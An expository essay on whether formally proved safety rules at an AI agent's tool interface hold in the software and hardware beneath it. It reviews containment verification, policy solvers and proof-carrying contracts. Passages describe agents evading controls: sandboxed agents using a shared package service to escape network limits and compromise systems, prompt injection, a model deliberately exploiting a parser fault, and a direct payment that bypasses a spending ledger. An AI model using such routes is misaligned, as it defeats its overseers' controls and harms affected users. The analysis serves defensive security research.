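# Whether safety guarantees proved at an AI agent's tool interface hold in the layers beneath it

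## The tool interface and the layers beneath it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using other software to read files, query databases, send messages or run code. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds the requests for action in that text and carries them out, so limiting what this program will carry out limits what the agent can do. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker therefore argues that the controls belong outside the model, in a layer that behaves the same way every time. Such a layer suits formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can do. Because the agent's possible actions form a short list, a proof can cover every sequence of them, regardless of what the model has read or how it has interpreted it. But the proof applies to a mathematical description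 of the list and its rules. Ordinary software and hardware carry out the actions, and they can break a rule that holds in the description.

A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model, and a tool call is a message that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside software, gives each tool a name, a description for the model to read, and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments and their types. A weather tool, for instance, requires one argument, a location, as a string of text. The tool interface is the set of such typed calls. The protocol lets a server change its list of tools, so a proof about every possible call must assume a fixed list.

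A schema specifies the form of a tool call but little else. It accepts the name of a private file as well as the name of a harmless one, since both are valid strings, so the Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs and implement their own access controls. The permission policy is the set of rules that determine which calls may run. In Brooker's example, a policy lets a customer-service agent call a refund tool only if the amount is below 500. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. The program enforces these rules, not the model, so a prompt can affect which calls the model attempts without changing which ones are permitted.

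### One call on its way down

For example, an agent might have two tools. `read_file(path)` returns the contents of a file, and `send(host, body)` sends text to another machine on the network. The agent works in the directory `/work`, called the workspace, which contains `keys.txt`, a file of passwords. The model outputs the call `read_file("/work/notes.txt")`.

The policy check comes first. It compares the requested path with the rules, but a path inside the workspace can lead outside it through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. Claude Code applies an allow rule only when the requested path and the file it resolves to both match the rule, and when it opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place.

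Then the tool code runs, perhaps a dozen lines that open the file and read it. A compiler or interpreter has turned those lines into machine instructions. The language runtime, the support code that comes with a programming language, translates "open this file" into a request to the operating system. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, checks whether the program may open the file, uses the directories to find it on the disk, and copies its contents. In a data centre, the kernel often runs inside a virtual machine. A lower-level program called the hypervisor simulates a separate computer for each customer, and the kernel's "disk" and "physical memory" are portions of the real ones.

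The processor runs all these programs and keeps them out of each other's memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple mechanism for this separation. A register holds a starting address and a length, the hardware checks every memory reference against them, and a further bit stops ordinary programs from changing the register. At the lowest layer, memory chips hold the bits, including the text of the notes and the policy's rules.

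| Layer | What the rest of the system relies on |
|---|---|
| Policy check | It sees every call and decides each one by the rules |
| Tool code | It reads the file that the check approved and has no other effect |
| Compiled program and language runtime | The machine instructions have the same effect as the source code |
| Operating system | A name leads to the right file, and programs stay apart |
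| Virtual machine | Each customer's kernel is alone on its simulated computer |
| Processor | Instructions have their documented effects and reveal nothing else |
| Memory | A cell keeps its value until a program writes to it |

The assumptions in the last two rows have both failed in practice, though they may look too obvious to write down. The first failed in Spectre, where a processor's predictions about upcoming instructions reveal secrets, and the second in Rowhammer, where repeatedly accessing some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours.

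A designer can place checks at several of these levels. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that enforcing a policy only at the tool calls can leave gaps. For this reason, Claude Code also has a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. Anthropic notes that any programs those commands start inherit the restrictions. The sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files, according to a University of Vermont guide. Anthropic advises running the whole agent program inside the sandbox or a container to put that tool behind the same boundary.

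For the two-tool agent, a kernel that confines the whole program to `/work` would block reads outside that directory even if `read_file` had a bug. It would help much less with `send`. Claude Code's network filter checks the hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a similar filter could block a forbidden `host` but could not check the `body`.

### Two rules

Under rule 1, the agent reads only files in the workspace. Under rule 2, nothing the agent sends depends on the contents of a secret file. The password file is in the workspace, so rule 1 allows the agent to read it, and only rule 2 then protects the passwords.

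To state either rule exactly one needs the notion of a trace, the sequence of observable events in one run of a system:

t = e₁ e₂ e₃ …

A short trace might consist of read(/work/notes.txt) followed by send(example.org, "done"). Write T(S) for the set of all traces that a system S can produce. A rule about single runs is then a set P of acceptable traces, and S obeys it when T(S) ⊆ P, which is the formulation in *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013). With W for the set of files in the workspace, rule 1 becomes:

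R₁ = { t : f ∈ W for every event read(f) in t }

Rule 1 is a safety property, meaning that any run which violates it does so at some finite point, after which nothing can put matters right:

if t ∉ P, then t has a finite beginning m such that no continuation of m is in P

If the fortieth event is a read outside the workspace, the first forty events are enough to establish a violation. A check that inspects each read before it happens and can block it is therefore enough to enforce the rule.

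Rule 2 is an instance of noninterference, a secrecy condition that Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, traces to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Let pub(t) stand for all the inputs of a run except the contents of secret files, and sent(t) for the list of hosts and bodies that the agent sent:

for all t₁, t₂ ∈ T(S): if pub(t₁) = pub(t₂), then sent(t₁) = sent(t₂)

*Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) gives the same condition for an ordinary program: if two runs start with the same value in a public variable, they end with the same value in it.

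The formula has to refer to two traces. Suppose that the agent reads `keys.txt` and then sends the digit 7. Nothing in that trace shows whether the 7 came from the passwords. Now suppose the agent runs again with different passwords in the file and everything else unchanged. If it sends 7 again, this pair of runs gives no sign of a leak. If it sends 3, the message depended on the passwords. The first trace is the same in both cases, so inspecting it alone could not have told them apart.

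Rule 2 cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. Suppose it were such a set, P. Let t₁ be the run that sends 7 and t₂ the run that sends 3. A system whose only trace is t₁ obeys rule 2 because it has no second run to differ from, and the same is true of a system whose only trace is t₂. P must therefore contain both t₁ and t₂. But then a system that can produce both traces would also pass the test, even though it leaks.

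So rule 2 is a rule about sets of traces, a hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty H is a collection of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when its whole set of traces is in the collection:

T(S) ∈ H

*Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) attributes the difficulty of reasoning about hyperproperties to the fact that traces cannot be judged in isolation. Noninterference is one of the easier hyperproperties, since two finite traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation, an observation that *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) credits to Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider. However, a monitor that watches the agent at work has only one of the two traces it would need.

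Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can send different messages without any secret being involved. Such runs would violate the formula above. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a small program that fails the simple condition for this reason. One remedy is a weaker condition, generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there exists a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. This condition is much harder to check because no finite set of finite traces can refute a claim that some further run exists. For rule 2, it is simpler to treat the random draws as public inputs, so that the two runs being compared share them.

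A crude policy can enforce rule 2 at the tool interface by refusing every `send` once the agent has read any secret file. Suppose the names of the secret files are public, and take two runs with the same public inputs and the same random draws. Until the first read of a secret file, the agent receives the same data in both runs, so the runs agree event by event. After that read, neither run sends anything. The two lists of messages are therefore equal, and rule 2 holds. However, an agent that has read `keys.txt` cannot even report that it has finished. A finer policy would require tracking which parts of a model's output derive from which parts of its input. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that the output may derive from all of the input.

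### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of a small, separate component that approves or refuses every access is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972) developed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study had to assume that a user might be malicious and able to run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares each reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that implements the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyze completely.

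Anderson tested a commercial system, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every reference. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

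*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same design to agents. The model takes the place of the malicious user's program, and the policy check at the tool interface is the reference monitor.

Anderson's second requirement, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, is that authority be checked on every access to every object. They extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when the normal checks may not be running. They also distrust any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, complete mediation means that every effect it can have on the world passes through the checked interface. Brooker's design ensures this with ordinary network controls. The agent's environment can send data only to a gateway, which applies the policy. Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools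 behind the gateway must not have unexpected side effects.

In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents were running in supposedly separate sandboxes during internal tests at OpenAI. Network restrictions blocked their direct access to the internet, but they could still use a shared service that supplied software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and they used it to get round the restrictions and compromise systems at both companies.

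### From the model to the running system

Anderson also saw that a sound design is only half of what is needed. Certification, in the study's terms, takes a proof that the modelled system is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. The usual name for such a correspondence is refinement: everything the implementation does is something the more abstract description allows. Let M be the model of the tool interface and S the running system. The events of S are system calls, network packets and the like, so a translation α first has to express them in the vocabulary of M:

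α(T(S)) ⊆ T(M)

Given a proof that T(M) ⊆ R₁, the two inclusions together imply that every translated trace of the running system obeys rule 1. This result covers only translated traces, so if a read that breaks the rule leaves no event for α to translate, the formula stays true even though the system has broken the rule. Complete mediation excludes that case, and without it a proof about tool calls gives little assurance.

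The step for rule 2 is less dependable. Barthe notes that the classic notion of refinement, which most statements of compiler correctness use, does not preserve security properties. The step also depends heavily on what the model records. The list sent(t) contains hosts and message bodies but not when each message leaves. If that timing varies with the passwords, an observer on the network can learn about them even though the two lists are identical.

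None of these inclusions comes free of assumptions. The components that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold make up the trusted base. If B₁ to Bₙ are the assumptions about them, the full claim for rule 1 reads:

B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ together imply α(T(S)) ⊆ R₁

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in the trusted base, and leaves tools out unless enforcement depends on them. Under rule 1, whether `read_file` belongs in the trusted base depends on the design. It does if only the policy check guards the workspace, because its code could open a file other than the approved one. If the kernel confines the whole program to `/work`, enforcement depends on the kernel instead. Anderson's list extended to compilers and hardware. Compilers had to be certified free of hidden entrances or have their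 output checked independently, and the model assumed that hardware worked properly or tolerated faults, because faults had caused few security problems until then.

We therefore need to know what any proved guarantee assumes and which of those assumptions anyone has established. A proof at the tool interface shows that M obeys the rule. For S to obey it, the tool code, the compiled program, the operating system, the processor and the memory must together produce only behaviour that M allows, with no effect that bypasses the interface. Rule 2 also requires that they let an observer see nothing that M leaves out.

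## Proving a rule for every tool call an agent can make

Nobody can predict every tool call a language model will request, so a proof about those calls has to hold whatever the model does. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) obtain such a proof by verifying the agent framework, which is the program around the model, instead of the model itself. They call this framework the containment layer and compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

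### An arbitrary choice in place of the model

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each Dafny procedure comes with a statement of what it must achieve, and the verifier accepts the procedure only if it can prove that statement. A procedure with no body stands in for the model. Its declaration specifies only the type of its result, an action, so the verifier must allow for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this havoc semantics. A real model returns one of these values at each step, so the proof covers it. The proof also holds if the model samples at random, because the actions in any finished run form one sequence and the proof covers all sequences.

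The framework itself becomes a state machine. In state s it receives an action a, emits an event e and moves to a new state s′. An event is an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file. When the framework refuses an action, it emits a special event that stands for no effect. The policy is a condition on single steps:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

The proof uses two such machines. The abstract machine M contains little more than the policy, so a person can read it and judge whether it expresses what they want. The concrete machine I follows the framework's code, with its counters, histories and early exits. Write m ~ i when a state of M matches a state of I, and d ≈ e when an event of M matches an event of I. Three conditions tie the machines together (their labels have nothing to do with the set R₁, which stood for rule 1):

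R1: the initial states match, m₀ ~ i₀

R2: if m ~ i, and I can move from i to i′ on action a with event e, then M can move from m to some m′ on the same action with some event d, where m′ ~ i′ and d ≈ e

R3: for any two steps matched in this way, if Π_M(m, a, d, m′) then Π_I(i, a, e, i′)

Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that if M obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, and R1 to R3 hold, then I obeys its own policy at every step, whichever model supplies the actions. The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Any run of I starts in a state that matches the initial state of M, by R1. Its first step has a counterpart in M on the same action, by R2, and the two machines end that step in matching states, so R2 applies again to the second step, and so on. This builds a run of M with the same actions. M obeys its policy on that run, and R3 then implies that I obeys its own policy at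 each step. The result is a refinement in the sense of the previous section. Because R2 concerns one step at a time, a finite proof covers runs of any length.

### Rule 1 on two calls

For example, suppose both machines keep a list of the paths the agent has read. Two states match if their lists are equal. The policy requires every path in a read event to be in the workspace.

Suppose the model requests `read_file("/work/notes.txt")`. The concrete machine finds that the path lies under `/work/`, emits the event read(/work/notes.txt) and adds the path to its list. Given the same action, the abstract machine emits the same event and adds the same path. The lists still agree, so R2 holds for this step, and the event satisfies the policy.

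If the model requests `read_file("/home/ana/letters.txt")`, the path fails the test, so both machines emit the no-effect event and leave their lists unchanged. The states match again, and the policy holds because there is no read event for it to restrict.

The verifier treats the path as an unknown string p instead of trying paths one by one. It considers one case where p passes the test and one where p fails, which together cover every path that any model could write. If the programmer had forgotten to apply the test after the first call, the concrete machine could emit read(p) for a path outside the workspace, where the abstract machine emits only the no-effect event. R2 would then have no matching step, and Dafny would reject the proof.

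Π concerns one run at a time, so it cannot express rule 2. It can express the crude policy from the previous section if the state records whether the agent has read a secret file. Theorem 3.2 can then show that every run obeys this policy, but deriving rule 2 from that still requires the separate argument about pairs of runs.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which an agent is a graph of small programs and each program's result determines which runs next. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have the same kind of loop at their core. The verified interface has four kinds of action. Its policy permits read events only for paths under the workspace root (rule 1), tool calls only to listed tools, and further steps only up to a fixed limit.

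Language models did the formal work that has usually made such projects slow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which the code would satisfy even if it were unsafe. The pipeline guards against this with an information barrier, so the step that derives the safety property receives the interface and a template of the rules, but no code.

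The pipeline ran four times, once with the barrier and once without it on each of two agent programs. One program reads files. The other performs retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Dafny proved every obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more than those with it because the model also had to read the source code. Time and token use were low, but the programs had few actions, and the test did not cover interfaces with dozens of them.

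Dafny then translated the verified code into the Python code that runs. Moon and Varshney gave the Python code sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and in every case it recorded only permitted events. This is good evidence that the translated code still refuses forbidden actions. However, the test relied on the program's own record, so it could not have revealed an effect that the program did not record.

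### What the theorem leaves to trust

Moon and Varshney state that the theorem proves safety for the concrete machine, which is itself a model, and not for the running Python. Their trusted base contains the policy, the relations that match states and events, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the language model's text into typed actions. The proof begins only after that conversion. They also assume complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity.

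The theorem does not cover direct Python calls that bypass the interface, or any file or network access that the agent's environment happens to provide. It also leaves out concurrency, bugs in the Python runtime, kernel vulnerabilities, side channels, timing and hardware faults. The Python runtime, kernel and hardware therefore belong in the trusted base too. A kernel could open the wrong file, for example, without changing the events that the proof describes.

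Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from such faults. They acknowledge that assurance for the usual sandboxes comes from auditing rather than proof, and they cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary programs gain higher privileges. The flaw had existed for nearly a decade when it was disclosed in April 2026. By contrast, seL4, a much smaller kernel, has its own machine-checked proof.

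### A rule that is true and protects nothing

The most instructive failure in the PocketFlow work happened inside the proof. The retrieval program has a list, `docs_read`, of the documents it has opened, and a second list, `allowed_docs`, of those it may open. The template of rules had neither. Its nearest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, with this rule:

for every x in tool_calls: x ∈ allowed_tools

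With the information barrier, the pipeline used the template's names as stand-ins. It represented opening a document as an entry in `tool_calls`, so the rule meant that every opened document was on the allowed list. Without the barrier, the language model's input showed that `docs_read` was a different field. The model left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step of the program, so `tool_calls` was always empty. Any statement about every member of an empty list is vacuously true. Dafny therefore proved the rule, but the program could have opened any document without violating it.

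Three automatic checks were supposed to catch bad specifications. The first confirms that the Dafny code parses and has consistent types. The second removes the proof's main content and confirms that Dafny then rejects it, because a specification that needs no real proof probably requires nothing. In the third, a language model plants a plausible error in the proof, and Dafny must again reject the result. The empty rule passed all three. The second and third checks alter the proof as a whole, and most of that proof concerned other matters, such as the step counter. Dafny rejected the altered proofs because those parts failed. Neither check tested whether each individual rule ever applied to anything.

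Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list mentioned in a safety rule is non-empty in at least one state that the program can reach. That check would have caught this case, but it would miss a list that is only partly complete, as when `read_file` records its reads but a new search tool opens files without recording them.

This problem also arises outside AI agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as language models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. The vacuous rule is an example, since the language model produced a correct proof of the wrong statement.

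### Narrow and wide interfaces

The value of a proof at the tool interface depends on which actions the interface offers. If the only way to read is `read_note(n)`, where n is the number of a note in the workspace, the model cannot express a read of anything else. With `read_file(path)` it can, so the policy has to refuse such reads. In both cases the effect of an action is clear from its name and arguments.

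A general shell tool, which takes any command as text, has no such limit. Moon and Varshney write that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If `shell` is on the list of allowed tools, the framework emits a tool-call event for an allowed tool whatever command the language model supplies, and the policy holds. The command may open any file that the operating system lets the program open, but the framework emits no read event for it. Rule 1 therefore remains true of the modelled events, whichever of those files the agent reads.

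A policy that inspects each command before it runs would have to work out which files an arbitrary program will open, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Allowing only a fixed list of exact commands would avoid this problem but make the interface narrow again. Otherwise, a lower layer has to provide the protection. The kernel can confine the shell to the workspace, or a monitor can observe what a command does at the operating-system level, as in *Tether* (2026).

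Coding agents get much of their usefulness from the shell, so a narrow interface makes them less useful. A wider interface of well-defined actions preserves more of that usefulness, but every new kind of action adds cases to the proof.

### Proofs about the policy alone

A less ambitious approach proves facts about the permission policy but does not verify the framework that enforces it. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) addresses how permissions change while an agent works for a long time in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. If an agent keeps asking for new permissions, a person who reviews each request can easily miss the one that grants too much access.

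Watson's method encodes the policy as logical formulas for Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true and can often prove that none exist. A containment query checks whether one policy stays within another. Let new(x) mean that the proposed policy allows request x, and max(x) that the widest acceptable policy does:

is there a request x such that new(x) and not max(x)?

If the new policy allows any call that the limit forbids, the solver produces an example. If the solver proves that no such call exists, the new policy grants nothing beyond the limit. For example, the limit might allow reads only under `/work/`, while a careless proposal allows reads of every path that starts with `/work`. The solver could then return `/work-old/salaries.txt`, which a reviewer can judge far more easily than two pages of rules.

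Other projects use solvers in the same way. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for CEL, a language for writing conditions. In its example, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent might tidy the rule to mention production only once. If the new version reads "in production and port 80, or port 443", it also allows port 443 outside production, and checking whether the two versions are equivalent reveals the difference. OpenShell is now adopting Cedar, a policy language whose developers also test its code against a formal model. One reason, according to Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026), is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always produce an answer.

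These proofs cover every request that the formulas can describe, but they check each request separately and do not cover the code that enforces the policy. They also depend on how accurately the formulas describe what a permission allows. For example, a policy might limit an agent to read requests on GitHub's web interface and separately let the program git connect to the same site. The first rule does not restrict git's own protocol, so an agent with suitable credentials can still change the repository. The solver will find this only if someone has encoded that git can write.

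Many policies are written in ordinary prose and must first be turned into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) have a language model extract the rules, then check them without a solver or prover. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. The checker looks for rules that block their own preconditions, refer to arguments that a tool does not have, or can never be satisfied. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13.2% of those for a shop. Checking was still necessary with a larger model, because six of its 91 candidates referred to arguments that did not exist.

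The surviving rules go into a gate that allows or blocks each call in microseconds without using a language model. On τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The gate blocks every call its rules forbid, so the remaining violations presumably come from rules that are weaker than the written policy.

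Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. On the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. With the gate, the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 79.2%, partly because the gate refused a legitimate payment whose account number appeared only in a bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted a payment to somebody the customer had paid before. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks, and because the policy allowed the payments, proving that the gate follows its rules would not have prevented them.

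The static checks establish that a rule can work, and say little about whether it is the right rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard, which proves that generated policy code meets a formal contract, gives a stronger guarantee at a higher price. The approaches differ mainly in what they cover:

| Work | What the result covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every sequence of typed actions | The modelled framework emits only events that the policy permits |
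| Watson | Every single request that the formulas can describe | A changed policy stays within a limit |
| Yu and colleagues, static checks | Every extracted rule, given the tools' schemas | The rule has none of the listed structural defects |
| Yu and colleagues, benchmarks | The runs in the test | Violations and successful attacks become rarer |

### More capable models

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, whereas methods that depend on a model's training or on reading its reasoning may weaken. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, and a more capable model can only choose among those sequences. The argument is sound within what the workshop abstract of *Containment Verification* calls "the modeled typed action boundary". For the running system, the guarantee still depends on the assumptions about the trusted base.

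A model's capability can matter a great deal when one of those assumptions is already false, although greater capability does not make any of them false. For example, the code that parses the model's output might mishandle one rare kind of malformed message. A weak model may never produce such a message, but a strong one that has studied the parser may produce it on purpose, so the same fault is riskier with the strong model. Similarly, the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had to find the gap in their network restrictions before they could use it.

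A more capable model may also do more harm within the rules. The policy covers actions, their arguments and the state of the system. Moon and Varshney leave out whether a message is true or manipulative, so the model can still use a permitted `send` call to send a convincing lie to a permitted host.

In their defence, Moon and Varshney note that the remaining assumptions concern ordinary deterministic code. Engineers can audit and repair it, and the repairs remain useful when a stronger model arrives. This is an advantage over assumptions about a model's motives, which nobody yet knows how to verify, but it depends on finding the faults in time. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 write formal models of the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions,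 errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. Moon and Varshney's state machine leaves out concurrency, among other things. A model that can find such errors for the people repairing a framework could also find them while running inside it.

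## From an approved call to its actual effects

A tool can do more than its description mentions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool described as writing content to a file. Before writing the file, its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. Suppose an agent calls this tool with the path `/work/notes.txt`. The policy check approves the call as a permitted write to a permitted path. The framework emits a write event, and any theorem about its events remains true. But it emits no event for the message to the metrics service, even though that message could matter to someone whose project is confidential.

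Containment verification assumes complete mediation, which excludes such cases. Whether that assumption is true depends on the tools. Judging it requires stating exactly how a tool's real effects must relate to a proof's description of them, and then finding out whether they do.

### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give an unusually complete statement of this relation. In their framework, the agent attaches a mathematical proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The rules form a contract, and the central part of the contract is a condition C on states. A state s records whatever matters for the rules, such as the money committed so far or the recipients of each document. Each tool T also has a model, which lists the states that may arise while the tool runs:

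D_T(i, s, s′): a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′

The model can be coarse. It may allow states that never occur, and for a remote service it might rest on nothing more than the published interface. Before the Airlock runs a call, the agent must prove the following for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

D_T(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′

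The second half means that the rules hold throughout the call, whatever the tool does, as long as it stays within its model. The first half is needed because a model that did not cover a call would list no states for that call, and the second half would then be vacuously true, like the rule about `tool_calls` in the PocketFlow test.

A fixed policy has to define in advance which calls are safe. For example, to keep a three-night hotel stay within 2,000 euros, a policy might cap each night at 600. It would then block a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent can choose any amounts as long as it proves at each step that the total stays within the budget.

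In return for this freedom, the agent has to find the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their own theorems in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs, but they leave open how often agents would find the proofs in time, and at what expense. The case for the framework is therefore theoretical so far.

### What the guarantee assumes

Their Theorem 5 states that the intended protection never lapses in the world while the contract is in force, whatever the agent is and whatever requests and proofs it submits. For contracts of a standard form, it also covers the ending. If the contract pays out, the agreed goal really held when the payment procedure began. If the contract terminates, a condition for termination had arisen. And if there is a deadline, one of these two procedures begins by then. The theorem needs seven conditions, and the agent's motives are not among them:

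| Condition | What it requires | A failure in a payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | Every proof that the checker accepts proves its statement | A bug lets a wrong sum through |
| Coverage | The models include every state that the real tools can bring about | The payment tool deletes an old entry, and its model omits this |
| Correct control routine | The Airlock starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls | The routine waits too long before stopping a service that charges by the minute |
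| Correct execution loop | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked, and only once | The amount changes after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain true of the world | The provider charges more than the recorded limit |
| Adequacy | Records that satisfy the contract imply safety in the world | The contract limits prices but omits fees |
| Isolation | The agent acts only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent has its own copy of the card number |

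The first four conditions are enough to show that the records always satisfy C. That alone is a modest result, since a system can keep impeccable records of something that did not happen. Fidelity and adequacy connect the records to the world. Write ρ(w, s) when the record s is a true description of the world w:

fidelity: if ρ(w, s) holds when a call starts, then ρ(w′, s′) holds for every w′ and s′ that arise during the call

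adequacy: if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w)

The argument then proceeds by induction. The records are true and compliant when the contract starts, and every call keeps them so. Adequacy then implies safety at each moment. Moon and Varshney's theorem has the same structure, with a relation between two machines in place of ρ. One side of ρ, however, is the world, which no proof checker can inspect, so proving that ρ still holds after a call requires assumptions about how banks, hotels and mail servers behave.

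Fidelity also depends on what a record is taken to mean. An authentic booking confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel may still cancel. After a cancellation, "the service confirmed this room on 3 May" is still true, but "the room is reserved" is false, even though the record hasn't changed. If the contract's goal is a room to sleep in, only the second meaning is adequate, and someone has to give reasons to believe the hotel will honor the booking.

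### A budget of 2,000 euros

The payment ledger in Ciliberto and colleagues shows how these conditions work together. The agent may pay merchants up to a total of 2,000 euros, fees included. A payment provider issues payment instructions, such as single-use card numbers, each with a spending limit. For instruction j, let r_j be the amount reserved in the Airlock's ledger, u_j the limit that the provider issued, and a_j the amount that the merchant has actually charged. Then:

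ρ: a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j for every j

C: the sum of all r_j is at most 2,000

Safe: the sum of all a_j is at most 2,000

Suppose the agent has booked the three nights, and the third hotel has not charged yet:

| Instruction | Reserved (r) | Limit issued (u) | Charged (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | 900 | 900 | 870 |
| Second night | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Third night | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,370 |

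Now the agent tries to spend 150 on a museum tour. It would have to prove that 1,900 + 150 ≤ 2,000, which is false, so no proof exists and the Airlock blocks the purchase. The Airlock would allow a tour that costs 100.

Adequacy holds here because each charge is at most its reservation, and the reservations total at most 2,000. Fidelity depends on the payment routine writing the reservation into the ledger before it requests the instruction from the provider. If the routine recorded payments only when the receipts came in, the ledger above would show 1,370, and a request for 600 would pass because it would bring the recorded total to 1,970. When the third hotel charged its 500, the total would reach 2,470, which exceeds the 2,000 limit.

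For the same reason, the routine keeps an entry even if the connection fails before the provider answers, because the provider may have received the instruction and may still act on it. If the routine tries again, it uses the same identifier, so the provider treats both messages as one payment. These reservations also protect the client after the contract has closed, because any late charges fall under limits that the ledger has already counted.

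Programmers can prove that the routine follows this discipline, but not that the provider never charges more than an instruction's limit, because the provider's system belongs to someone else. If the provider allows an overrun of up to 20 euros, the ledger has to reserve 920, 520 and 520 euros, a total of 1,960, which leaves 40 for everything else. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties go through all such assumptions before they sign and note whether each one has a proof, whether a named party is responsible for it, whether some measure reduces the risk, or whether they simply accept the risk. They add that a promise to take responsibility for a failure does not replace evidence that the provider respects its limits. If the provider overcharges, the client may get the money back, but the theorem's guarantee has still failed.

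### When the agent has another way to act

Suppose the agent has kept the family's card number from an earlier task and pays a shop 700 euros directly. The total charged is now 2,070. The ledger still shows 1,900 and satisfies the contract, and the checker, the models and the loop have all worked correctly. But fidelity has failed, because the ledger has no entry for the direct payment.

Redesigning the records would not restore the guarantee, because it would only change which condition fails. If the state included the account's live balance, the direct payment would immediately show up as a breach of the budget. Coverage would then fail if the tool models left out such payments, since the real system would have reached a state that the models exclude. If the models included them, nobody could prove any call safe, because the agent might make a direct payment while the call was running.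 The Airlock would then refuse every request, and the control routine could not meet its own condition either. If the parties instead loosened the meaning of the records so that a compliant ledger counted as a true description of the overspent account, adequacy would fail.

Isolation must prevent the agent from changing the world, the records or a running tool except through calls that the Airlock runs for it. The agent here includes the model, the program around it and every process they start, and none of these may make such changes directly through a file, a network connection, shared memory or a message to another process. The usual way to do this is to run the agent in a container or a small virtual machine, with no network route except perhaps to the company that runs its model, and to keep all passwords and payment credentials with the Airlock.

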